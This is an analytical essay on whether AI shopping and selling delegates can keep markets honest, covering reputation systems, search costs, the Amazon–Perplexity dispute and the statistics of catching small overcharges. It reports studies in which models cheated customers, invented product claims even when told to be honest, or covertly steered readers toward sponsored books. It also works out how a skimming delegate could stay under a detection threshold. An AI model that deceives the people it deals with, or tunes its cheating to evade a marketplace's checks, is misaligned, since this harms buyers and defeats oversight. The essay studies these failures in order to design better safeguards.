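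The altruistic agents that the researchers included can't explain the result by themselves. According to the instructions printed in the longer 2025 version of the paper, ten agents in the prisoner's dilemma had to be altruistic and ten had to pursue their own gain, even at others' expense. Cooperation averaged 9% with neither reputations nor gossip and 93% with the full system. If all agents count equally, the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time in the first case, and the selfish agents cooperated at least 86% of the time in the second. The altruists did give cooperative agents someone to cooperate with, and a population of purely selfish agents might never have started cooperating. The longer version repeats this setting with two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperation reached 95% with RepuNet for both models, compared with 10% and 25% respectively without it.

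Gossip added little, perhaps because it contained few warnings; in the energy setting, about 90% of it was positive. Agents seem to have learned mostly from their own bad experiences and then left the partners responsible. That works among 20 agents who keep meeting, but it is a bad sign for shared records, because a cheated agent that leaves without reporting it doesn't warn the next buyer.

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' own experience was not enough. The 30 agents were simple programs, not language models, that learned by trial and error which actions earned the most. In each round, every agent picked a partner for a prisoner's dilemma, and the partner could not refuse. The payoffs were those in the bicycle example, with 1 added to each.

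When agents knew only how others had treated them personally, exploitation became the most common outcome. The researchers then let one randomly chosen bystander watch each game. After about 17,000 episodes of training, more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents, the rate fell to about 85%, but adding a second bystander raised it above 90% again. In another version, agents had a 30% chance of being able to use everyone's last move, and cooperation settled at around 85%. That 30% chance is close to the one-third break-even point for the bicycle, but the mechanism is different and the match may be a coincidence.

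Partner choice also helped exploitative agents for a while, because by the middle of training they had learned to seek out agents that always cooperated. Their advantage shrank when more agents learned to copy a partner's last known action. A delegate that can choose its counterparts can also choose ones to exploit, so the right to turn down a proposal probably matters as much as the right to make one.

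### Consumers who went back to the cheats

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found much less avoidance. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 into the expert market from Erlei's earlier study, where an expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to a consumer with a big problem. This time each market ran for 16 rounds, a length disclosed to all the agents.

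In some markets the experts kept the same labels throughout, so a consumer could remember which expert had failed it. In others the labels changed every round. Consumers saw only their own history and could not warn one another. Still, a consumer whose problem went unsolved knew that the expert had cheated, because the expensive treatment always worked.

In a one-round version with no rules against cheating, GPT-5.1 consumers avoided every expert except those told to maximise the two sides' total payoff, whose prices were very low. Over 16 rounds, the other experts cut their prices too. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, almost all consumers visited one from the fourth round onwards, even though these experts gave the cheap treatment to everyone with a big problem. Experts with no stated objective behaved almost as badly.

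The table shows what the four consumers earned together in an average market. They would have earned $102 by staying out throughout.

| Experts' objective | Labels | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Reported earnings | Earnings if half of problems were big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | changing | 100% | $160 | about $79 |
| Own payoff | fixed | 100% | $55 | about $67 |
| None stated | changing | 100% | $103 | about $41 |
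| None stated | fixed | 87% | $184 | about $71 |

Going by the reported figures, recognising the experts reduced consumers' earnings by $105 when the experts were self-interested and raised them by $81 when the experts had no stated objective. Both differences are statistically significant, and Erlei and Meub conclude that the effect of reputation on AI agents depends on the context.

The last column, calculated from the paper's figures for prices, visits and treatments, suggests a simpler explanation. The reported earnings add up only if the share of visits that were for big problems varied a lot between conditions. With self-interested experts, that share must have been about 31% when labels changed and 52% when they were fixed. With no stated objective, it must have been 37% when labels changed and 27% when they were fixed. In each pair, consumers earned more in the condition with the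 smaller share of big problems, and that share has nothing to do with reputation.

At the intended share of one half, fixed labels would make little difference with self-interested experts. They would help somewhat with the other experts, which cheated slightly less when consumers could recognise them. Consumers would earn less than $102 in all four conditions. So the evidence that recognising a cheat can hurt consumers is weak, but the reported earnings understate the evidence that these consumers failed to stay away.

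The AI consumers did choose between experts, but mostly by price. Each expert who had any customers served about three of the four consumers on average, compared with about 1.5 in a 2011 experiment with people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The people weren't good at refusing to trade either. Those who could recognise their experts earned 0.94 a round, which is also less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out. The human experts behaved a little better when consumers could recognise them, giving the cheap treatment for 64% of big problems instead of 73%.

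The experts' instructions made far more difference than anything the consumers did. Experts told to care only about fairness cheated on 2% of big problems when labels changed and 5% when they were fixed. Self-interested experts cheated on at least 97% even when consumers could see which treatment they had received.

### Why the results differ

The consumers in Erlei and Meub's markets had no honest expert to go to. All four experts ran on the same model with the same objective, so a consumer who left one cheat could only go to another or stay out of the market. RepuNet's agents, by contrast, could look for the ten altruists. An honest expert in Erlei and Meub's markets would have had to charge more to cover the expensive treatment, so consumers who choose by price might well have ignored it. Giving one of the four experts a different objective would be enough to test this.

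The agents also had very different prompts. RepuNet's agents had to judge each partner and then decide whether to keep it, and ALIGN's saw a log of other agents' judgements. Erlei and Meub's consumers got a list of past prices, choices and payoffs, with some hints about the rules, and had to work out for themselves that an expert who fails twice may not be worth visiting again. This difference may well be the main reason for the conflicting results, though none of the experiments isolate it. If it is, avoidance depends partly on how a provider sets up its delegates. A shopping delegate told to find the lowest price could keep buying from cheats that a more careful prompt would lead it to avoid.

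Whether records were public or private only partly explains the results. RepuNet worked almost as well without gossip, when agents relied only on their own experience. Private experience failed in Leung and colleagues' study, but those agents could not refuse a partner who picked them.

Some models change their behavior in a known last round. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others used an extortion strategy, cooperating just often enough to keep the other side cooperating. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good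 reputation, and otherwise its choice also depended on the partner's facial expression. A counterpart that knows which model it is facing could use these differences to plan its own defection.

Over the whole game, the three models cooperated with generous partners 91% of the time and with extortionists 18% of the time. This 73-point gap is more than double what is needed to make honesty pay in the bicycle game. Reputation had a much weaker effect. Before the first round, the researchers told the models either that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known. The models cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% of the time with those described as competitive, a 20-point gap that would be too small to make honesty pay in the bicycle game.

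A questionnaire is weaker evidence than a record of past deals, and 20 rounds of actual conduct could have outweighed it. The gap might be larger in a one-off sale, where the buyer has only the advance information. But the models in the study by Tewolde and colleagues did see records of actual conduct, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a stranger.

Two other recent studies are more encouraging about reputation. *SODE* (2026) measured how strongly a model's cooperation depends on its opponent's public score, and found 0.53 for reasoning models and 0.37 for ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small simulated societies. The agents tended to favour their own group after watching its members favour each other, but an individual's reputation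 overrode the group label. When one member betrayed others, agents gave that member fewer points and did not punish the rest of the group. A delegate that behaves like this would avoid a cheating seller without avoiding honest sellers on the same platform.

Even a single model does not always behave the same way. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had groups of twelve agents play a donation game in which the recipient got double what the donor gave up. A donor could see what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After twelve rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

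Only groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o's donations declined. But Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold ends up in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, and all three models are now old. Still, the same model with the same instructions produced both a cooperative society and an uncooperative one, so one successful simulation is weak evidence of what would happen in a real market.

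These experiments are all simulations, in which no principal can lose anything. Project Deal involved real belongings, but Anthropic designed it to compare strong and weak bargainers and did not test whether agents would avoid known cheats.

Other agents may think worse of an agent that refuses to cooperate with a cheat. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) describes how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged players in a three-player game. Given only the rules, the consequences and the players' reputations, both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection in almost every case, regardless of the recipients' reputations. This is close to image scoring, which penalises refusing a known cheat. A second prompt explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation against free riders and that defection can sometimes be acceptable. A marketplace whose agents rate one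 another would probably need a similar explanation in its rating instructions.

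## Who can afford to refuse a deal

In the donation game, a victim always does better to walk away, but many exploitative deals leave the victim better off than no deal. An overpriced repair still gets the bicycle back on the road. The owner may know exactly how the repair shop treats people and go there anyway, and a sensible delegate would make the same choice on the owner's behalf.

What a party would get by refusing is its outside option. Refusing an exploiter pays if

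*outside option* − *cost of finding it* > *what the exploiter leaves you*.

Suppose a fair repair is worth 5 points to a cyclist after paying for it, and a repair at an overcharging shop is worth only 2. If a second shop offers the fair deal and finding it takes 1 point of time and trouble, refusing is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the cyclist should refuse. If the overcharging shop has the same record but is the only one in town, the cyclist can only patch the bike at home, which is worth 1.6, so the cyclist should accept the overcharge.

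The search may also fail. Suppose the cyclist must spend 1 to visit each shop and learn how it treats people. Another visit gains the cyclist 3 if that shop is fair, so it is worthwhile only if more than a third of the other shops are fair. With public records, the cyclist can go straight to a fair shop.

Search costs let a shop exploit its customers somewhat even when every rival is fair. A shop that leaves its customers 4.1 will keep them, because leaving would get them 5 from a fair rival minus a search cost of 1. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond showed that the exploitation can then get much worse. Every shop can cut what it leaves customers to just over 4. Once 4 is normal, a shop can cut to just over 3, and the process stops only at 1.6, where customers would rather stay at home. The argument assumes that buyers learn a shop's terms only when they get there and that all of them face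 search costs. A reliable record undermines the first assumption, and AI delegates may undermine the second.

A cyclist with no alternative could still refuse in the hope of changing the shop's behaviour. Each refusal would leave the cyclist 0.4 worse off, but if the shop gave in, every later repair would be worth 3 more. A shop with a thousand customers has no reason to give in to one, though, so it would take many customers refusing together.

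### How people treat partners who can leave

*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) tested whether people behave better towards partners who could go elsewhere. The researchers recruited 1,039 people online in the United States and Japan to play a trust game. One player could send up to 100 points to the other, the researchers tripled the amount sent, and the recipient decided how much to return. The sender could then pay to punish the recipient, who lost 3 points for every point the sender spent. The participants thought their partners were people, but they were computer programs.

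The researchers told half of the participants that they could switch partners after two rounds, and the other half that they would keep the same one. Everyone also answered a questionnaire about how easily the people around them could form new relationships. Those who thought that others could easily do so returned more points and spent less on punishment, even when a partner had cheated them. Telling people that they could switch had no effect on punishment and no overall effect on how much they returned. Among Americans, though, views of other people's options predicted generosity only when participants knew that switching was possible.

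The main finding is a correlation, and people who see their society as fluid may differ from others in many ways. The participants also only imagined that their points were money. Still, the finding suggests that a general belief about other people's options keeps people fair, and that one line of instructions does little to change that belief. An AI delegate may be easier to sway. Its principal could tell it that its customers have nowhere else to go, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would then treat them worse.

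Of the participants who could switch, 38% chose to. The odds of leaving were more than four times as high if the partner had cheated and three times as high if the partner had punished them. Punishment seems to have driven away participants who were nearly fair more than those who cheated. Among participants who returned 40% of the points, which left both sides with a gain and nearly equal totals, 73% of those who were punished wanted to leave, compared with 33% of the rest. Among those who returned 30% or less, which left the partner with a loss, the figures were 44% and 32%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A delegate that penalises every small shortfall could therefore lose suppliers that are nearly fair and keep the ones that cheat.

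### Exploiters that keep their customers

With the bicycle's payoffs, cheating stops being profitable once a third of counterparts refuse to deal with the cheat. If more than two thirds of them have no acceptable alternative, fewer than a third can refuse, and cheating remains profitable even when every record is accurate and everyone reads it. People can then use a dominant seller's reputation to predict how it will treat them, but the reputation gives the seller no reason to treat them better.

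A seller that can tell its customers apart does even better. It can be fair to those who might leave and overcharge the rest, and if the first group writes most of the reviews, the seller's rating will look good. Delegates could make this easier, since a seller's agent can ask each buyer how urgent the repair is and whether anyone else has quoted a price. A buyer's agent that answers candidly reveals how badly the seller can treat the buyer without losing the sale.

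Sellers can be in the same position with a platform that brings them most of their orders, as can suppliers with a dominant buyer. Retail Insight Network reports that New Jersey's attorney general has filed an antitrust suit accusing Amazon of abusing such power over the firms that deliver its parcels. The company behind a popular model could also become too big to refuse. If delegates running on one model placed 60% of a shop's orders, the shop would probably keep serving them even if it knew the model bluffed.

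Other parties have plenty of choice until they commit themselves. Suppose a bicycle shop needs a parts supplier. Any supplier's service is worth 7 to the shop, but connecting the shop's ordering system to a supplier costs 2, so a fair deal is worth 5. Once connected, the shop would have to pay 1 to find another supplier and 2 to connect again, which leaves 4 of the 7. The current supplier can therefore raise its prices by almost 3 without losing the shop, which would end up with barely more than 2 after subtracting the 2 it spent on connecting. Economists call this hold-up.

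A supplier's record is useful to the shop only before it connects, and only if earlier customers reported what happened well after they had connected, not just in the first month. A contract that fixes prices in advance is better protection if the shop can foresee what the supplier might change. Principals face a similar risk with their own providers, because someone who has spent a year teaching a delegate their preferences would have to start again with a competitor.

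Fair partners can also run out of capacity. Suppose 100 cyclists need repairs this week and the honest shops can handle 25. The other 75 would gain 2 from an overcharging shop and 1.6 from a home repair, so they will use the overcharging shop. That shop loses only a quarter of the market, less than the third that would make cheating unprofitable. The honest shops could expand, but that takes time. They could also raise their prices, as the theory of biological markets predicts when good partners are scarce, but then customers would gain less by choosing them. Delegates would make the shortage more abrupt, because they can all read the same record at once and book every honest shop within minutes. Software services are less exposed, since a provider with spare computing power can run more copies.

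### When a large platform refuses

Being able to refuse a deal helps most those who lose least by refusing. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that the AI company Perplexity stop using the agents in its Comet browser to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). The agents shopped from customers' accounts at the customers' request. Amazon sued in November under the federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and in March 2026 a district court barred the agents from the store.

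The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on August 4. The law firm Cooley explains the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Comet takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing the store. It also found little evidence of serious harm in Amazon's complaint that the agent might not choose the best product or price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

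The ruling covers only the anti-hacking laws and leaves Amazon free to argue that agents breach its terms of service. The court also suggested that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the store directly, might be treated differently. On September 10 the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

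Amazon then turned to contract law and its own technical defences. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. As of late September 2026, no court order kept Perplexity's agent out of the store, the case was back before the district court, and Amazon was blocking other agents without waiting for a ruling.

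Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details and scrapes account data. Meta has said the agent cannot see passwords. If Amazon is right, its refusal is close to what advocates of verification would recommend, since a store can reasonably want to know what it is dealing with. But Amazon's spokesperson also said such agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate." On that principle, Amazon could turn away an agent that had fixed all these faults. Perplexity argues that Amazon is stifling rivals to promote its own AI tools and advertising, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

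Amazon loses little by blocking Meta's agent if most customers who see the blocking message place the order themselves, because its outside option is then almost as good as the deal it turned down. Meta loses access to a store that many of its users want. A small bicycle shop that blocked the same agent might lose the sale. Blocking also makes it harder for shoppers' agents to compare Amazon's prices with other stores', so people who rely on those agents have more trouble finding an alternative.

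### Whether agents look for a better deal

Those who rely on competition have a good reply to part of this: agents make searching easier. If checking another repair shop costs 0.1 instead of 1, it is worth doing even when only one shop in twenty is fair. Diamond's argument also weakens once some buyers compare every shop, because the shops have to compete for those buyers and may not be able to tell which ones they are. Easier search doesn't help in a town with only one shop, but it may help with hold-up if agents can also do the work of switching suppliers.

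This reply assumes that agents look around. In Microsoft's open-source simulation *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had agents shop on behalf of customers at businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, that had their own agents. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music, and got no benefit from an order that missed any of them. The customer's agent could search, message restaurants, receive offers and pay. Its instructions were to find a restaurant that met every requirement at the lowest price.

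When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, raising the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

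One likely reason is that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so a fast reply gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. An agent that writes to more restaurants gets more poor offers early on and may accept one before the good offers arrive. It then behaves as if it had no outside option, even though a better offer may arrive seconds later. Exploitative sellers could profit by quoting quickly, because a shop that inspects a bicycle before quoting will reply later than one that guesses.

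Bansal and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from their study design and the limits of the agents they tested. For example, they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be more patient. Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 consumers did compare experts, but they were shown the prices and didn't have to search for them. Without waiting for better models, a provider could write ordinary code that stops a delegate from paying until it has collected, say, five offers or waited ten minutes, a delay that would hardly matter to someone whose bicycle will be in the shop for a week.

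## Detecting exploitation that is subtle or noisy

Buyers can refuse an exploitative seller, or warn others about one, only if somebody notices the exploitation. A customer will probably notice a latch that snaps on the road. But if a shop charges $51 for a $50 repair, or replaces a chain with a year of life left in it, the bicycle works and the customer sees nothing to complain about. Buyers in simulations have had more information. Erlei and Meub's consumers knew that an unsolved problem meant fraud, and Lei and colleagues' buyers learned the true quality of everything they bought. Without such knowledge, a buyer has no grounds for challenging a warrant.

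A seller can steer a buyer towards its preferred product without saying anything false. *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, excludes fake reviews, invented former prices and false urgency, leaving only the order, prominence and timing of true information. Checking the shop's statements one by one would therefore reveal nothing wrong. The steering may also be unintentional. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes platforms that put high-bidding sellers in the positions that AI shoppers favour. The platform profits from the shoppers' bias even if it does not understand it.

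People rarely notice when a chatbot steers their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot told to promote those books. Only 22.3% of the readers who used this chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported bias.

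A fifth of readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so one choice proves nothing, and the readers who noticed nothing were not careless. An auditor with ten readers' choices and the list of sponsored books could have much stronger evidence. Five or more sponsored picks out of ten would occur 3% of the time by chance and 85% of the time with the openly persuasive chatbot. But the readers never compare their choices, and the shop holds the list.

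### How many deals it takes to catch a 2% skim

Small overcharges are harder to find. Suppose a seller's delegate adds 2% to every price, and honest prices for comparable goods have a standard deviation of 15% of the typical price. A marketplace could average how far the seller's prices are above the typical price and flag the seller if the average is too high.

Chance affects that average too, but less as deals accumulate. Over *n* deals its standard deviation is 15%/√*n*. To flag no more than 5% of honest sellers, the marketplace has to set the threshold 1.645 of these standard deviations above zero. To catch 80% of the skimmers, the 2% skim has to be another 0.84 above the threshold. So

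2% = (1.645 + 0.84) × 15%/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 350.

The number of deals depends on the square of the noise divided by the skim, so halving the skim quadruples it.

| Skim per deal | Deals needed if honest prices vary by 15% | Deals needed if they vary by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,390 | 155 |
| 2% | about 350 | 39 |
| 5% | 56 | 7 |
| 10% | 14 | 2 |

A customer who applied this test to a single purchase would flag the skimmer 6.5% of the time and an honest seller 5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. If 350 customers pool the prices and descriptions of what they bought, they can catch the skimmer even though none of them suspects anything. Pooling star ratings would not help, since all 350 may be satisfied.

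Pooling deals averages out random variation in prices, but not an error in the estimate of the typical price. An honest shop whose bicycles are 2% better than their descriptions suggest looks the same as a seller skimming 2%, and more data makes a false flag more likely. Hard bargaining can also cause false flags. The stronger model in Project Deal sold the same items for so much more than the weaker one that a price test would need only a few deals to flag a seller using it. The test also misses a skim that is widespread. If most sellers use the same model and it adds 2% everywhere, the typical price rises by 2% and the test flags no one.

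A delegate that knows the rule can adapt to it. With 350 deals, the threshold is an average overcharge of 1.3%, so a delegate that tracks its own average can take about $1 extra on each $75 sale instead of $1.50 and never exceed it. It can also overcharge on goods whose honest prices vary most. If honest prices for vintage bicycles vary by 40%, detecting a 2% overcharge on them takes almost 2,500 deals.

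To stay below the detection threshold, the delegate has to take less per sale as its record grows. After 3,500 deals that threshold is 0.4%, or about 31 cents a sale, so with ten times as many deals the delegate can take only about three times as much money in total. However, the marketplace can't repeat the same test after every sale, because each repetition gives an honest seller another chance to fail. It would need a test designed for continuous checking, which takes more deals to catch the same skim.

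### Why most flagged agents would be innocent

Suppose the marketplace tests 10,000 delegates, of which 2% are exploitative. With the same error rates, it flags 160 of the 200 exploitative delegates and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only about a quarter of the 650 flagged delegates are exploitative. If the marketplace published the list, most of its warnings would be about honest sellers, who may have a right to contest them.

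The marketplace can do better by collecting more evidence, though skimmers keep skimming in the meantime. If it tests the 650 again on their next 350 deals, about 128 exploitative and 25 honest delegates fail a second time, so 84% of those who fail twice are guilty. Alternatively, it could wait for about 870 deals per delegate and flag only one honest delegate in a thousand. It would still catch 160 skimmers, along with only about ten honest delegates.

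A test can deter exploitation even if most of the delegates it flags are innocent, because deterrence depends, as with warrants, on how much more often the guilty are fined than the innocent. Over 350 sales at $75, a 2% skim brings in $525. Skimming raises the chance of being flagged by 75 percentage points, so a fine of just over $700 for every flagged seller makes it unprofitable. Even if the fine stopped all skimming, the marketplace would still fine about 500 honest sellers a total of about $350,000 to prevent the $105,000 that the 200 skimmers would have taken. The fine might still be worth it if skimming would otherwise spread to many more sellers, but it seems better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

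### How misjudgements spread and good records wear out

So far one marketplace has done all the judging. If each agent judges for itself, a single misreading can damage the reputations of others. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tests the leading eight, the rules that sustain cooperation when all players share the same judgments. In the paper's model, each player keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. Observers miss some interactions and misread others, mistaking cooperation for defection or defection for cooperation.

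With such errors, the punishment dilemma can arise even when nobody cheats. If Alice mistakes one of Bob's honest deals for cheating and refuses him next time, agents that consider Bob honest will think badly of her. Any agent that missed her refusal will then think badly of those who turn her away. The agents' opinions of one another diverge even though they all follow the same rule.

Each of the eight rules competed with players who always cooperate and players who always defect. Bystanders saw nine in ten interactions and misread 5% of them, and the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. Four of the rules almost disappeared, including simple standing and stern judging. Players who used stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random, although the rule does very well when verdicts are public. A fifth rule survived half the time, but its users considered everyone bad and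 never cooperated. The most successful rule made up 89% of the population over time. The three rules that supported some cooperation typically kept it below 70%.

An agent judging whether a price was 2% too high will misread far more than 5% of its observations, so private judgement should do even worse with subtle exploitation. Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, tested two fixes. Letting players occasionally forgive a bad act made things worse, because each act of private forgiveness created another disagreement. Replacing "good" and "bad" with a numerical score worked much better, because one misjudged act rarely changes the overall verdict. With scores, four of the eight rules sustained high cooperation despite considerable noise. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes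 such nuanced opinions as a natural feature of real reputation systems, and both eBay and Cairn keep scores.

Even a public record that everyone interprets the same way can stop keeping a seller fair. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a seller who meets a new buyer in every round. The seller may be committed to fairness or may be fair only when that is profitable, and buyers see only a noisy public signal of each deal.

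Suppose that fair treatment produces a good review 90% of the time and exploitation produces one 80% of the time. If buyers are 50% sure that a seller is the committed type, one bad review lowers that to 33%. If a long record has made them 99% sure, the same review lowers it only to 98%. Exploiting one more customer then barely harms the seller's reputation, so a seller who is fair only when it is profitable will start exploiting customers. But if the seller exploits everyone, the bad reviews accumulate, and buyers' confidence falls from 99% to 50% after about a hundred deals.

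Cripps and colleagues prove that buyers in this situation eventually find out which type they face, however much the seller values the future, so no seller can keep a permanent reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest in a single deal. With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last, because one exploitative deal would reveal the seller's type. The theorem doesn't establish how long the reputation survives, and a patient seller can earn a lot from it in the meantime, so the result is weaker for a shop that expects to close in five years.

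The three economists conclude that reputations last only if something keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty about sellers, such as the possibility that a seller's type will change. AI delegates can already change in this way, since principals rewrite their instructions and providers update their models. Discounting old ratings, as Cairn does, might also help by keeping buyers from becoming so sure of a seller that a bad deal no longer changes their opinion.

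### Working out who caused a bad deal

Even when everyone agrees that a deal went badly, the seller may not be to blame. The broken latch could have at least five causes.

| Cause | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The seller told its delegate to hide the fault | The delegate's instructions, or mistakes that nearly always favour the seller |
| Incompetence | The delegate had the fault in its notes and failed to mention it | Mistakes that cost the seller as often as they help |
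| Bad luck | A sound latch failed | A failure rate no higher than for similar bicycles |
| The buyer's own error | The buyer's agent skipped the inspection it was offered | The agent's log, and other customers who fared well |
| A fault elsewhere in the chain | A workshop wrongly told the seller that the latch was sound | The same fault at other sellers who used that workshop |

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell deliberate exploitation from incompetence. The researchers simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents for 30 days, copied each market, and had the model being tested control 20 of the agents for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. One version added instructions to get money out of other traders, for example by selling items the agent didn't have. The table shows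 how many of the tested sellers' deals the platform recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

A buyer learns little about a seller's intentions from one such sale. If 2% of sellers have told their delegates to exploit, the combined figures imply only about a 4% chance that the seller behind one bad sale is an exploiter. Even a long record of such sales would not help much with GPT-5.4-mini, because its failure rate was nearly the same under both sets of instructions.

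Other instructions fall between the two. When agents had sales targets and deadlines but were not asked to break any rules, their attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107. The principals in this version wanted speed, and buyers were worse off as a result.

An investigator can learn more from a delegate's written reasoning than from its sales. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 considered overstating an item's condition 72 times in its reasoning and tried it twice. When told to exploit, it considered this 1,025 times and tried it 677 times. An investigator who could read that reasoning could easily tell a seller who gave ordinary instructions from one who told the model to exploit, but the seller controls the logs and could withhold or edit them.

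### Penalties that do not need the truth

A marketplace could instead ignore causes and penalise bad results, as long as honest sellers are rarely penalised. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such a penalty for sellers who invent product features in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They built simulated markets from real brand catalogues, each with 30 competing merchants. A language model wrote each merchant's listings after seeing some of the product's true features and what rivals were advertising. An added claim counted as fabricated if the full catalogue did not support it. Under competitive pressure, the four models tested fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added, even when told to be honest.

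The simulated marketplace never sees the catalogue. It sees only complaints, which come from some of the buyers who were misled and, by mistake, from about 5% of satisfied ones. Every seller has a reputation between 0 and 1, which determines how many buyers it reaches and slowly recovers over time. Each round, the marketplace lowers it by

*c* × (1 + *λ* × reputation) × (complaint rate − tolerated rate),

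or by nothing if the complaint rate is at or below the tolerated rate. The tolerated rate is 7.5%, high enough to cover mistaken complaints, and *c* sets the overall severity. The term with *λ* makes the same excess of complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as a seller with no reputation left. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less about the same lies. Their formula therefore works against the problem that Cripps and colleagues describe, where a good record makes cheating cheap.

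In 30 market draws for each model, honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under this rule and 89% to 96% under five alternatives. The 89% came from the same formula without a tolerated rate. For all four models, the rule also had the lowest total of misled buyers and lost honest sales.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales. By itself it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when they also received a short note after their rating fell. The note suggested that they reconsider whatever might have caused the drop, but didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the merchants' memory, the share of fabricated claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A principal has some reason to add such a note, since lying now reduces sales, but a marketplace can't add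 one to a delegate it doesn't run.

Like the price threshold, the tolerated rate lets a careful seller lie without penalty. The researchers' formula implies that a seller can invent a tenth of its added claims if 30% of misled buyers complain, and all of them if only 7.5% do. A model told to exploit this margin invented 47% to 77% of its added claims and lost its reputation, but the models in the study are more than a year old, and a newer one may calculate better.

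The tolerated rate is also hard to set. Yang and colleagues propose estimating it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most merchants behaved like the models in the study, nearly honest sellers would be a minority, and the marketplace would treat ordinary lying as background noise and tolerate it.

### What audits add

An audit replaces an estimate with a fact about a particular seller. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays people according to what they claim and can check only some claims. In their model, a false claim is unprofitable if

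*chance of an audit* × *penalty* > *gain from the false claim*.

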